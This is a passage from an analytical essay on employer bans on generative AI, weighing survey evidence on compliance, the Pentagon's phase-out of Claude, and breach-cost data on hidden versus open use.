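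A ban on a class of information is harder to enforce than a ban on a product, because data loss prevention software has limits. At one Australian operator, such software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. That could mean the software was working well, staff were ignoring the rule, or many alerts were false.

Employers can also ban a single feature. Some of the Australian operators switched off agent functions, which they regarded as high-risk, and left the rest of the product available. This is sensible because an agent with access to a file can delete it or send it to someone, while a chatbot can only give bad advice about it. The same reasoning applies to AI browsers, in which an assistant can act on websites where the worker has already signed in.

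The managers reported no secret use of agents. One called what staff were doing "very casual shadow AI". This suggests that a ban on agents would be easy to enforce, though it may only mean that few staff wanted agents yet. Some administrators at these companies could install whatever they liked, and they are the people most likely to try agents.

### Discipline, and the removal of Claude from the Pentagon

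A clear rule also makes discipline easier. If an employer has only told staff to be careful, as Samsung's chip division did, a manager who wants to punish someone for pasting in source code has to argue about what "careful" meant. Under a ban, the manager only has to show that the employee used the tool. A rule against putting source code into outside services would be just as clear, but the manager would have to show what the employee typed, which is difficult if the employee used a personal account.

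The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026 tested how well orders and the fear of punishment could stop staff from using a tool they already relied on. The dispute behind it was over Anthropic's terms, not leaks by staff. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on "all lawful uses", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic rejected this demand on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using its products, Michigan Public reported in *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk.

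A Pentagon memo of 6 March gave military commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and contractors 180 days to stop using them on defence work. Only the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant an exemption, and only for mission-critical work with no viable alternative, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

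Some staff complied with the ban, while others delayed. In Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), one official said that people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", and that some had gone back to searching data by hand in Excel. Others were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer at one federal agency planned to stall in the hope that the government and Anthropic would settle. A ban is evidently harder to enforce when people expect the employer to reverse it, even if their careers are at stake.

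A second memo in April also moved Hegseth's original six-month deadline from 27 August to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The Air Force didn't issue its own order until 21 May. Contractors also had trouble finding Claude, because a program can depend on it through another supplier without the user knowing.

The phase-out nonetheless seems to have worked. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, estimated that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A month later Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Nvidia, with no operational impact (Stan,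 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reason to describe the change as painless, because Michael's department ordered it and Palantir sells Maven, the military intelligence platform that had relied on Claude.

Another official told Vincent that they paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems. The official didn't say whether any of this was government work, and blamed the difference on features missing from the Pentagon's approved AI platform, such as agents and access to email. Still, opponents of bans worry about this kind of gap, because removing Claude from the Pentagon's networks doesn't stop staff from preferring it.

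The Pentagon made the designation under two separate laws, and the litigation over it continues. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one version was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other version by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*), and on 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case.

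### When restrictions hold

Restrictions held best on equipment the employer controlled. The IRS could block TikTok on a phone it managed, and the House could delete Copilot from its own computers. Classified networks are the extreme case, because staff can't open a personal Claude account on them. No employer in these cases showed it could control what people did on their own phones.

Bans also worked better when staff lost little. A tax clerk doesn't need TikTok, and an engineer with Copilot can manage without DeepSeek. Resistance and delay came mostly from people who needed the tool, such as the Pentagon developers with half-built workflows. Supplying a substitute reduces that resistance, which is presumably why some of the Australian operators blocked public chatbots only after rolling out an approved one.

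A ban also needs someone to check compliance. The IRS had a law, a deadline and blocking software, but it took outside inspectors to find the 23 forgotten devices. A workable exception process probably helps by giving people with a real need an alternative to breaking the rule, although the IRS investigators had one available and didn't use it.

These employers are mostly governments and operators of essential services, which have unusual power over their networks and staff. A design agency whose employees work on their own laptops meets almost none of the conditions. Generative AI is also useful to many more office workers than TikTok was, so they give up more under a general ban.

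### Where the two sides part

Both sides expect some people to break a ban, and most of them want employers to supply approved tools eventually. They disagree about how much a ban reduces use, and whether it does so only on the employer's own devices. They also disagree about whether secret use is harmful enough, compared with open use, to cancel out the benefit of that reduction.

Supporters and opponents of bans also draw different lessons from earlier technologies. Several of the Australian managers compared banning generative AI to banning pens or phones, while a supporter of bans can point to removable drives, which the military banned until it had safeguards. The last disagreement is about how well the alternatives protect data. An employer has little need of a ban if inventories, information-classification rules and approved tool lists work well by themselves, but it may need one to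 back them up if they don't.

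## How far a ban reduces use

The best evidence on how employers' rules affect the use of generative AI comes from Denmark, where the national statistics office can reach every resident through a digital mailbox and has records of where people work. In November and December 2024, it invited 115,000 workers to take a survey for the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard. About 25,000 people from 7,000 workplaces completed it. They worked in 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including software development, teaching, accounting, law and office work.

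### Use under different policies in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) report in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* that about 43% of these workers said their employer encouraged the use of chatbots, 21% said it allowed them without encouragement, and 6% said it prohibited them. Another 13% said there was no policy, and 18% didn't know. Bans were rare by then, but they remained in some jobs that involve sensitive data or need high accuracy, such as financial advice and law.

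Chatbot use varied widely with what the employer did. Humlum and Vestergaard looked at whether employers encouraged use, supplied an enterprise chatbot or provided training. Where the employer had done none of these, 41% of workers had used a chatbot for work at least once and 7% used one daily. Where the employer had only encouraged use, the figures were 76% and 18%. Where it had done all three, they were 93% and 28%. These are estimates for a typical worker, adjusted for occupation, age, gender and experience.

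The 41% is for the "no initiative" group, which combines workers whose employer allowed chatbots, prohibited them or had no policy with workers who didn't know the policy. Most of these people were not prohibited from using chatbots, so the figure doesn't show how many people use them regardless of what their employer thinks.

The average for such a mixed group is almost useless for estimating chatbot use among workers under a ban. An earlier version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reported 47% use among all workers without encouragement, only about a tenth of whom were under a ban. That average would result if 20% of the workers under a ban and about 50% of the rest had used a chatbot, or if 40% of those under a ban and about 48% of the rest had.

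The appendix to that version compares workers under a ban with everyone else. Use differed significantly between the two groups (p < 0.01) at all four frequencies the economists tested, from "ever" to "daily". They plotted the rates on a chart but didn't print the numbers. The differences could still be small, because about 1,500 respondents were under a ban, and in a sample of that size a gap of four or five percentage points would probably be significant.

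The "ever used" measure also makes bans look weaker than they are, because it counts past use that a ban can't undo. Somebody who tried ChatGPT in early 2023, before their employer banned it, or who used a chatbot in a previous job, still counts in late 2024 as having "ever used" one for work. Daily use is a better guide to what people are doing now, although it misses somebody who pastes in a contract once a month.

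### Whether the policies caused the difference

A firm full of enthusiasts is more likely to encourage chatbots, and its staff would have used them more even without encouragement. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore call their estimates descriptive.

They also give some evidence that the policies affect use. Firms' age, size, productivity and ownership explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations, so firms that were alike in these respects often had very different rules for similar workers. When the economists adjusted for these characteristics and each worker's mix of tasks, the gap in use between encouraged and other workers fell only slightly, from 36.5 percentage points to 34.7. Less visible differences, such as having a manager who likes new technology, could still explain part of the gap.

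The survey also relied on workers to report their employer's policy, and keen users may be more likely to notice that their employer encourages chatbots. To check this, Humlum and Vestergaard used coworkers' reports instead, and the association between encouragement and use was about twice as large. They reported no such check for bans, where the likely error is different. Workers who break a ban may claim in a government survey not to know the policy, even though the invitation promises confidentiality. If many did so, the answers of the "not allowed" group would make workers under a ban look more obedient than they are.

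Counting users also understates how much policies matter. According to the 2025 version, among people who had used chatbots for work, those who were encouraged to use them spent about 2.9% of their working hours on them, compared with about 1.6% for those who were not. Since 83% of encouraged workers and 47% of other workers had used a chatbot at all, this averages out to roughly 2.4% of working time across the first group and 0.75% across the second. Encouraged workers were less than twice as likely as others to have used a chatbot, but they spent about three times as much of their working time on chatbots.

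A ban may have a similar effect on people who don't stop entirely, because secret use on a phone is tedious. But the Danish comparison is between encouragement and no encouragement, so it is only indirect evidence of the effect of a ban.

In the economists' model, people use a chatbot if they expect the benefit to exceed the trouble, so encouragement tends to draw in workers who gain less than those already using it. The model also implies that a ban would first deter the people who gain least. Those who continued would mostly be the ones who find chatbots most useful, and tightening the rules further would have less effect on them.

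### Workers who saw a benefit and held back

Humlum and Vestergaard ran their first survey a year earlier, between November 2023 and January 2024, when more employers restricted ChatGPT. About 18,000 workers in the same 11 occupations completed it. The researchers did not ask whether employers encouraged chatbots, so the two rounds can't show how a worker's use changed when the employer changed its policy. They did ask people why they weren't using ChatGPT.

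In *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) showed each worker six typical tasks from the worker's occupation and asked whether ChatGPT could halve the time each one took. In 50–60% of the cases where workers thought it could, they did not intend to use it in the next two weeks. The most common reasons were a need for training (43%) and employer restrictions (35%). Fewer than 10% said they were afraid of being replaced or of becoming dependent on the technology.

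This is good evidence that some workers obey a ban. They believed ChatGPT would save them a lot of time, and it was free, but they did not use it, partly because their employer told them not to. Many of these workers had not found a way around the rules, although opponents of bans tend to assume that workers who see a large benefit will.

The 35% who reported restrictions are a share of the workers who saw a time saving from ChatGPT but still didn't plan to use it. Chicago Booth's summary of the research, *Which Workers Are Embracing AI?*, describes them as 35% of workers, which could be mistaken for a share of everyone surveyed. The figure leaves out anyone who used ChatGPT despite a restriction, so it can't be used as a compliance rate. Respondents could also give several reasons, and some may have cited a restriction because it sounds more respectable than never having got round to using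 the tool.

Differences between occupations are consistent with restrictions reducing use, but they don't isolate the effect of restrictions. ChatGPT had been used by 34% of financial advisers, compared with 79% of software developers. Among the advisers, 82% reported at least one obstacle to using it on tasks where they thought it would help, compared with 37% of the developers. Restrictions were a more common obstacle in jobs that handle sensitive information. But office clerks used ChatGPT almost as little as financial advisers, and lack of training or interest may explain much of the clerks' low use.

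In an experiment within the survey, Humlum and Vestergaard showed a random selection of workers what experts thought ChatGPT could do for their tasks. This moved the workers' own estimates about 15% closer to the experts', but two weeks later they were no more likely to have used it. A larger change in beliefs, or a longer wait, might have produced more use. Employer restrictions and the need for training were again among the things that held people back.

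### What people say they would do under a ban

An experiment can avoid the problem that different kinds of employers choose different rules. For *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?* (2024), Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson surveyed 595 students at NHH, a leading Norwegian business school, between November 2023 and April 2024. Some students read a scenario in which the school explicitly allowed generative AI, and others read one in which the school banned it. All then said whether they would use it for their schoolwork. The researchers had registered the experiment and their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

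With AI permitted, 87.3% of the men and 82.8% of the women intended to use it. Under the ban, the figures were 66.7% and 45.6%. About 55% of the students were men, so intended use fell from roughly 85% to 57% overall. The ban would therefore put off about a third of the students who would otherwise have used AI.

These figures may not apply to an employer's own staff. Students typically work on personal laptops and risk a bad mark or a disciplinary hearing, while employees often work on managed computers and risk losing their salary. Students may also see a ban on AI in coursework as a rule about fairness or learning, while office workers may see a ban as a rule about protecting customers' data. NHH's students were also unusually heavy users, in the top 5% of Norwegian programmes. Most of these differences suggest that a ban at work would deter more people than a ban at a business school,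 although an employee with a deadline may have more to gain from breaking it.

Intentions are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. The students answered anonymously in class, so they had little reason to pretend they would obey, but saying you would defy a ban carries no risk. In the Danish experiment, workers who received good news about ChatGPT were slightly more likely to say they would use it, but they did not follow through.

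When the American accounting and consulting firm EisnerAmper asked workers what they would do if their employer banned AI, 28.3% said they would keep using it and another 14.5% said they might. Even combined, these shares are well below the Norwegian students' figure. This question was also hypothetical, and people who have never faced a ban may not know how they would react to a blocked website or a warning from a manager.

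### Unequal compliance

The ban in the Norwegian experiment deterred women much more than men. Women's intended use fell by 37.2 percentage points and men's by 20.7, so the gap between them widened from less than five points when AI was allowed to 21 points when it was banned. The difference was largest among students with the best school grades. Under the ban, women in this group did not intend to use AI, while men at every grade level did. Only 328 students gave a valid grade, so this last result is based on small groups.

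Carvajal and colleagues asked about attitudes that could help explain the difference. Half of the women disagreed that using ChatGPT to help with assignments was cheating, compared with 64% of the men. People who already have doubts about a tool probably need less pressure to give it up. When ChatGPT's first answer wasn't what they wanted, 55% of women made at least two more attempts, compared with 71% of men.

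The Danish survey of 2023 doesn't contradict the Norwegian answers, although men in it were more likely than women to say that employer restrictions held them back. The question went only to people who saw a benefit in ChatGPT but weren't planning to use it, and women more often said they needed training. Workers who don't know how to use a tool don't face the choice of whether to obey a ban on it.

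Encouragement seems to have the opposite effect to a ban. In the 2024 Danish survey, the gender gap in use was 11.9 percentage points where employers didn't encourage chatbots and 5 points where they did. In surveys of NHH students, a gender gap in constant use disappeared after the school published clear guidelines on AI in December 2023. The group surveyed afterwards was small and included students at a different stage of the course, so the guidelines may not have been the cause.

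Because compliance is unequal, a ban changes who uses AI as well as how many people do. Based on the Norwegian figures, women would make up about 44% of users if AI were allowed and 36% if it were banned. If the people who ignore a ban also produce more, their employer may end up rewarding them for breaking it. In a separate survey of 1,143 Norwegian managers, Carvajal and colleagues found that 65% would promote a hypothetical worker who had become more productive by using AI. The managers weren't considering someone who had broken a ban, but a manager who sees only the finished work may not know that a worker broke one.

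### Italy's block on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. This let researchers study a sudden loss of access that neither workers nor employers had chosen.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky studied how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected software developers. The number of software releases in Italy fell by about 50% over the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. Other measures of output did not change significantly. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found more interest in tools for getting around internet blocks.

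The usual interpretation is that Italian developers worked badly for two days after losing ChatGPT, then got around the block. They may have, but they could also have recovered by switching to another AI tool or going back to how they had worked a few months earlier. A fall in releases alone is also weak evidence of a fall in work, since a developer can postpone a release by two days and write just as much code. Interest in circumvention tools is not a measure of how many people used them, or of whether they used them for work.

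Italy's block was stronger than an employer's ban in one way and weaker in two. It covered personal phones and home computers, which an employer's network block doesn't reach, so ordinary users could not avoid it just by switching devices. But nobody faced dismissal for getting around it, and an employer can also stop staff from installing circumvention software on company laptops. The Italian case is therefore much better evidence of how people respond when a website becomes unavailable than of whether they obey a manager who tells them not to visit it.

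### Why the surveys give such different figures

Headlines about shadow AI report anything from a quarter of workers to nearly everyone. Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things.

| Source | Who or what was counted | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | UK employees | Had used AI tools the employer had not approved | 71% |
| MIT study cited by DNV | Companies | Had workers who used personal AI tools | Over 90% |
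| Butler | Government professionals | Use unapproved AI tools | About 27% |
| Butler | Professionals across industries | Use unapproved AI tools | 34% |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers whose employer took no initiative | Had ever used a chatbot for work | 41% |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | The same workers | Use a chatbot for work daily | 7% |
| EisnerAmper | Workers | Would continue under a ban | 28.3% |
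| Carvajal and colleagues | Norwegian business students | Would use AI under a ban | 66.7% of men, 45.6% of women |

The MIT figure is the highest partly because it counts companies rather than workers. Suppose each worker has a one in ten chance of using a personal chatbot for work, independently of the others. A company with 25 employees then has a 93% chance of employing at least one user (1 − 0.9^25). Over 90% of companies could therefore have some personal chatbot use even if nine in ten workers had none.

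How often people use the tools matters nearly as much. Among the Danish workers whose employers took no initiative, about six times as many had ever used a chatbot as used one daily. A survey question about whether people have ever used a tool will produce a high figure even if most of them tried it only once.

Samples differ too. Humlum and Vestergaard chose occupations in which chatbots are useful, so their rates are higher than they would be across a whole country's workforce, which includes bus drivers and nurses. They could check their respondents against official records of age, earnings and occupation. They also offered randomly chosen workers larger prizes for taking part, and the extra people who took part gave similar answers. This makes it less likely that AI enthusiasts were overrepresented among the respondents and skewed the results.

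Many of the organisations that publish such surveys also have something to sell. Microsoft, for example, sells approved AI tools, and a high rate of unapproved use is a good argument for buying them. The 71% could still be right, but a company in that position has little reason to publish a survey showing that most staff follow the rules, so the published figures may be higher on average than the true rates.

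The largest source of confusion is the difference between unapproved and forbidden use. Use counts as hidden here only if the employer bans it, and only about 6% of the Danish workers said their employer did. Even if all of them had secretly used a chatbot, hidden use of this kind would have involved about 6% of workers in these occupations, far below 71%.

That ceiling is approximate. An employer may allow Copilot and forbid everything else, and its staff would probably tell a survey that chatbots are allowed. If they then use ChatGPT on a personal account, they break a ban the survey didn't record. Danish employers may also be more relaxed than British or American ones. Even so, a figure for unapproved use mostly measures how slowly employers have approved tools, and it can be very high in a country where hardly anyone is breaking a rule.

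### What the figures imply for an employer

The Danish and Norwegian evidence suggests that bans reduce use. Some workers gave up a tool they thought would halve the time a task took, and cited their employer's restrictions as a reason. A written rule is unlikely to end use, though, because many people say they would ignore one. The size of the reduction is uncertain, and it probably varies with how useful the tools are to the staff and how much of their equipment the employer controls.

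In the earlier example, a ban at a firm of 1,000 people was assumed to cut the number of users from 500 to 100. People's stated intentions suggest a smaller drop. If the 500 behaved as the Norwegian students said they would, about 335 would continue. On EisnerAmper's figures, about 140 would continue, or 215 if everyone who said they "might" continue did so.

In the original example, a ban backfired only if a secret user was more than five times as harmful as an open one. That threshold falls to about 3.5 times with 140 secret users, 2.3 times with 215, and 1.5 times with 335.

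A ban with technical enforcement should reduce use more than these figures suggest, because both surveys covered only rules, not blocked websites or locked-down laptops. People who keep using chatbots despite a ban would probably also use them less often than they would with permission, which lowers the damage each of them can do. An employer could improve these estimates by comparing its network logs before and after a ban and surveying staff anonymously to cover use on phones. If it introduced the ban in some departments a few months before others, it could also separate its effect from the general growth in AI use.

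## Whether hidden use does more damage than open use

Whether a ban backfires depends partly on how much more harm employees do when they use AI secretly than when they use it openly. Secrecy worsens some harms much more than others, and it may reduce a few.

### Disclosure of confidential or personal data

On 5 May 2026 Community Bank, a regional bank in Pennsylvania, discovered that somebody had used an unauthorised AI application to handle customer information. The exposed data included names, dates of birth and social security numbers, according to the *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) that the bank's parent, CB Financial Services, filed with the US financial regulator. The parent judged the incident material because of the volume and sensitivity of the data, but expected no material effect on its finances. It did not name the application or say whether the bank had banned it.

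The same text reaches the same supplier whether or not workers hide their use, but secrecy affects what happens next. Workers who expect to be fired have a good reason to say nothing. If they feel able to admit what they shared, they can tell the security team within the hour, and the team can have the chat deleted, change any exposed passwords and warn customers.

The text also stays in the worker's account. A manager at one of the Australian infrastructure operators told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that if you paste customer data into ChatGPT, you will "have customers sitting in your history". If the account is personal, the worker keeps that history after leaving the company. But this is equally true when the employer permits personal accounts, so it is more a reason to provide enterprise accounts than a reason to avoid bans.

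Staff at the Australian operators had uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets, regulatory submissions and internal surveys to public AI tools. At one operator, someone breached privacy by sharing code that contained personal information. Managers generally described the incidents as minor, and none reported a malicious leak. This is only mildly reassuring, because the operators found the incidents mostly through monitoring, so they reflect use that the employer could see. Some managers also judged severity by whether customer data had got out, although a drawing of a water plant may be more useful to a saboteur than a customer's address.

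Logs of data flowing into consumer accounts are useful for finding a problem, but they are poor evidence for comparing hidden use with open use or for judging a ban. They miss use on phones, and a count of uploads doesn't show how many did any damage. One operator's logs showed "a huge volume of documents being uploaded into ChatGPT", though the manager gave no number.

### Breach of contract or professional duty

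A lawyer who pastes a client's contract into a chatbot may break a promise of confidentiality even if no outsider reads it. Hiding this doesn't make the breach worse, but it keeps the employer from meeting the duties that follow from it.

After Community Bank found its leak, its parent took two days to decide that the incident was material and filed its report four days later. It also began notifying customers and spoke to banking regulators. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, lists federal banking guidance, state notification laws and class actions among the legal risks for financial institutions in this position. The bank could not address these risks until it knew about the leak. Notification deadlines often start only when an employer discovers a leak, so concealment may not put the employer in further breach of the law. But until then, its customers don't know that somebody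 may misuse their details.

When employees hide their use of AI, a regulated employer also lacks records it may need to explain a decision. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that such records were also missing where employers tolerated informal use and nobody documented it, so open use helps here only if somebody keeps records.

### Errors that nobody checks

The clearest public example of harm from forbidden, hidden use is a federal court decision that had to be withdrawn. On 30 June 2025 the chambers of Judge Julien Neals, of the federal district court in New Jersey, released a decision in a case involving the company CorMedix. Neals withdrew it after litigants pointed out errors. In a letter replying to Senator Chuck Grassley, he explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research "without authorization, without disclosure", against the policies of his chambers and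 the law school.

The ban hadn't prevented the use, but it was weak. FedScoop reports that Neals had given it only verbally and has since put it in writing. The draft also reached the public docket before his chambers had done its routine reviews. Secrecy may have contributed, because a judge who knows that ChatGPT did the research has an obvious reason to check every citation. But it can't have been the whole cause, since the routine reviews were worth doing anyway.

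A very similar failure happened under a second federal judge, Henry Wingate of Mississippi. One of his law clerks used the AI search tool Perplexity to pull together information from the case file, and an unreviewed early draft ended up on the docket, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. Wingate called it "a draft that should have never been docketed" and blamed the missing review. Nothing in the account suggests that the clerk was breaking a ban.

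The judges' remedies differ in how much they depend on staff being honest about using AI. Neals adopted a written ban for clerks and interns, along with several levels of review, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Wingate now requires a second independent review, and staff must print every case they cite and attach it to the final draft. The printing requirement catches an invented case even if the clerk never admits to using AI, because there is no case to print.

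An approved tool does little to prevent this kind of harm, because an enterprise contract controls where the text goes but the answers can still be wrong. One of the Australian managers described people accepting a claim because "that's what Copilot or ChatGPT said", and Copilot was the approved tool at many of these operators. Staff with permission to use AI can at least tell a reviewer that they used it, though some won't.

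### Attack through a connected tool

An AI tool with access to a work account can expose the employer even if the worker never types a secret into it. In April 2026 Vercel, an American company that hosts websites, traced a break-in to a small AI tool used by one of its employees. According to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026), attackers had compromised the tool's connection to Google Workspace, Google's office software, which may have affected hundreds of users at many organisations.

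The connection used OAuth, a standard that lets an app access an account without the password. The user approves a list of permissions, and the app receives a token that gives it that access. Whoever stole the token therefore needed neither a password nor a second login code. Yagub Rahimov, the chief executive of Polygraf AI, said the employee had signed up with a work account and granted broad permissions, IT Brief New Zealand reports.

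Neither report shows that Vercel had banned the tool or that the employee had hidden it. But hidden use would make an attack like this worse. Connections to AI tools often stay active long after people have forgotten them, and security teams mostly can't see them. An employer that knows about a connection can cut it off the same day the AI supplier announces a break-in.

On the other hand, a worker hiding a chatbot on a personal phone has good reason not to connect it to a work account, where the employer might notice. Employers can also block such connections on accounts they administer. A technical ban is probably most useful against connected tools, because the danger depends on access that the employer controls.

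Approved AI carries some of the same risk. In IBM's 2026 annual study, more than 20% of breached organisations reported an attack on their AI models or applications. Compromised connections, applications or plug-ins caused 27% of these attacks (IBM, 2026). Breaches involving prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the AI reads, cost $5.89 million on average (IBM, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge*, 2026).

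### What IBM's breach figures measure

Most claims about the cost of shadow AI come from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm sponsored by IBM, conducted 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. One in five reported a security incident involving shadow AI, and another 11% weren't sure. Breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organisations with a high level of shadow AI ($4.74 million) than at those with little or none ($4.07 million). IBM has a commercial interest in a large difference because it sells security and AI governance products.

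The $670,000 is the difference in average breach cost between organisations with high and low shadow AI use, whatever caused their breaches. People often treat it as the extra cost of a breach caused by shadow AI. The average across the whole study was $4.44 million, which implies that about 55% of the organisations were in the "high" group. Only 20% reported an incident involving shadow AI, so many of the breaches behind the figure had no known connection with it. Breaches involving shadow AI averaged $4.63 million, about $190,000 above the overall average.

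Even that smaller difference may have other causes. Organisations with a serious shortage of security staff had breach costs of $5.22 million, compared with $3.65 million for the rest. An understaffed security team is probably also bad at keeping out unapproved AI. IBM acknowledges that it left out variables that might explain its results, and that margins of error cannot be calculated with its sampling method.

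IBM also estimated how much each of 30 factors raised or lowered the cost of a breach. Shadow AI added $200,321, only slightly more than the $193,511 added by "adoption of AI tools."

None of this evidence shows the effect of a ban. IBM counts any use without the employer's approval or oversight as shadow AI, and 63% of the organisations had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. Much of the shadow AI in the study may therefore not have broken any rule. Because every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach, the study also can't show whether shadow AI, or a ban, makes a breach more likely.

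The study's figures suggest that secrecy does not routinely delay the discovery of a breach by months. Organisations took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach involving shadow AI, only six days longer than the overall average. Their own security teams found 57% of these breaches, compared with 50% of all breaches. However, the study could not include leaks that nobody discovered.

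IBM's 2026 report covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The share of incidents involving shadow AI rose to 43%, and their average cost rose to $5.39 million from $4.63 million a year earlier, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Breaches in general also became more expensive that year. If the average cost of shadow AI breaches had risen at the same rate as the overall average, it would have reached about $5.2 million, so the general increase accounts for roughly three quarters of the rise.

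The doubling in frequency is more striking, but more bans are an unlikely explanation, because controls on AI became less common as incidents rose. The share of organisations without governance to manage AI or detect shadow AI rose from 63% to 68%. Among those that did enforce AI governance, the share requiring IT approval for new AI fell from 45% to 38%, according to *Shadow AI Data Breach Cost 2026* (Few-Wiegratz, 2026), an article for SureCloud, which sells software for tracking AI tools. Staff were probably also using more AI, which would raise the number of incidents under almost any policy.

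### An invented break-even calculation

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much more harmful hidden use would have to be than open use for a ban to backfire. Suppose that in a firm of 1,000 people, 600 use consumer chatbots if there is no rule, and 250 keep using them secretly under a ban. Suppose also that each open user does one unit of harm a year, and each hidden user does *k* units.

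Without a rule, total harm is 600 units. Under the ban it is 250*k*. The ban reduces harm only if *k* is below 600/250, or 2.4.

Suppose the firm supplies an approved tool instead. If 800 people use it, each doing a tenth of a unit of harm, and 120 people still use consumer chatbots openly, total harm is 80 + 120 = 200 units. A ban without an approved tool results in less harm only if *k* is below 200/250, or 0.8, so a hidden user would have to do less harm than an open one.

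This result depends heavily on how many people give up consumer chatbots for the approved tool. If 400 people still used consumer chatbots, total harm would be 480 units and the threshold would rise to 1.92. If 520 did, the approved tool would be no better than having no rule, and the threshold would return to 2.4. The result also depends on how safe the approved tool is. If each of its 800 users did half a unit of harm instead of a tenth, total harm would be 520 units even with only 120 people on consumer chatbots, and the threshold would be 2.08.

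An employer can also supply an approved tool and ban the rest, as some of the Australian operators did. Suppose this ban is as effective as the first, so it cuts the 120 remaining users of consumer chatbots to 50, all of whom hide their use. Total harm is then 80 + 50*k*.

| Policy | Harm if *k* = 0.5 | Harm if *k* = 1.5 | Harm if *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Ban, no approved tool | 125 | 375 | 750 |
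| Approved tool, consumer tools allowed | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Approved tool, consumer tools banned | 105 | 155 | 230 |

Adding a ban to an approved tool reduces harm whenever *k* is below 120/50, or 2.4. This threshold is the same as before because it depends only on the share of users the ban stops. Opponents who compare a ban alone with an approved tool mostly show the value of the approved tool, which an employer can provide with or without a ban. A ban might be less effective once employees have an approved tool, since anyone who still prefers ChatGPT after receiving Copilot may be hard to dissuade.

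### How large *k* might be

For leaks, *k* is roughly the product of three ratios, each comparing a hidden user with an open one: how often they enter text, how likely each entry is to contain something sensitive, and how much damage each leak does. If secrecy cuts use to a third and leaves the share of sensitive entries unchanged, a hidden user's leak would have to do more than seven times as much damage as an open user's for *k* to exceed 2.4.

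Delay alone probably doesn't make hidden use several times as harmful. In IBM's 2026 study, as Baker Donelson reports, breaches that took more than 200 days to identify and contain cost $5.65 million on average, about 1.3 times the $4.32 million average for faster ones. Delay may explain only part of that difference, because slow breaches may also be more complicated to begin with. For hidden use to be several times as harmful, the people who defy a ban would probably have to be much more careless than their colleagues, or use the tools nearly as much as before.

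A value of *k* above 2.4 therefore looks unlikely for ordinary leaks, so a ban that stops 350 of 600 users probably does less harm than having no rule. If a ban stops fewer users, a smaller *k* is enough to make it more harmful than no rule. At the Norwegian students' level of compliance, the threshold was only about 1.5. Unchecked errors could also raise *k*, because a reviewer can't allow for AI use that nobody has disclosed.

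The comparison between a bare ban and an approved tool is much harder to settle, because plausible values of *k* lie on both sides of 0.8. The calculation also leaves out the productivity lost under a bare ban, and most employers would accept a few extra units of harm to keep that productivity.

Nobody has measured *k* well. That would require comparing what hidden and open users type and what happens to it afterwards, and hidden users have a reason not to cooperate. The harm done by each user of an approved tool is almost as uncertain, because a contract that stops a supplier from training on company data doesn't stop staff from misusing the answers. At one Australian operator, AI analysis revealed private information, such as what other employees earned, without breaking any access rule.

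It should be easier to find out how many people an approved tool draws away from consumer chatbots. Managers at the Australian operators said that approved tools reduced the use of public ones but didn't fully replace them, especially where staff thought the approved tool lacked features. They gave no figures. An employer that allows both can ask staff which chatbot they used, and staff have much less reason to lie when they aren't breaking a rule.

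## Restrictions on email and internet access

Companies that kept email out altogether are hard to find, although people who expect bans on generative AI to fail often say that companies once banned email, or the whole internet, and had to give up. The best-documented email bans came from employers who already had email and thought their staff were sending each other too much of it.

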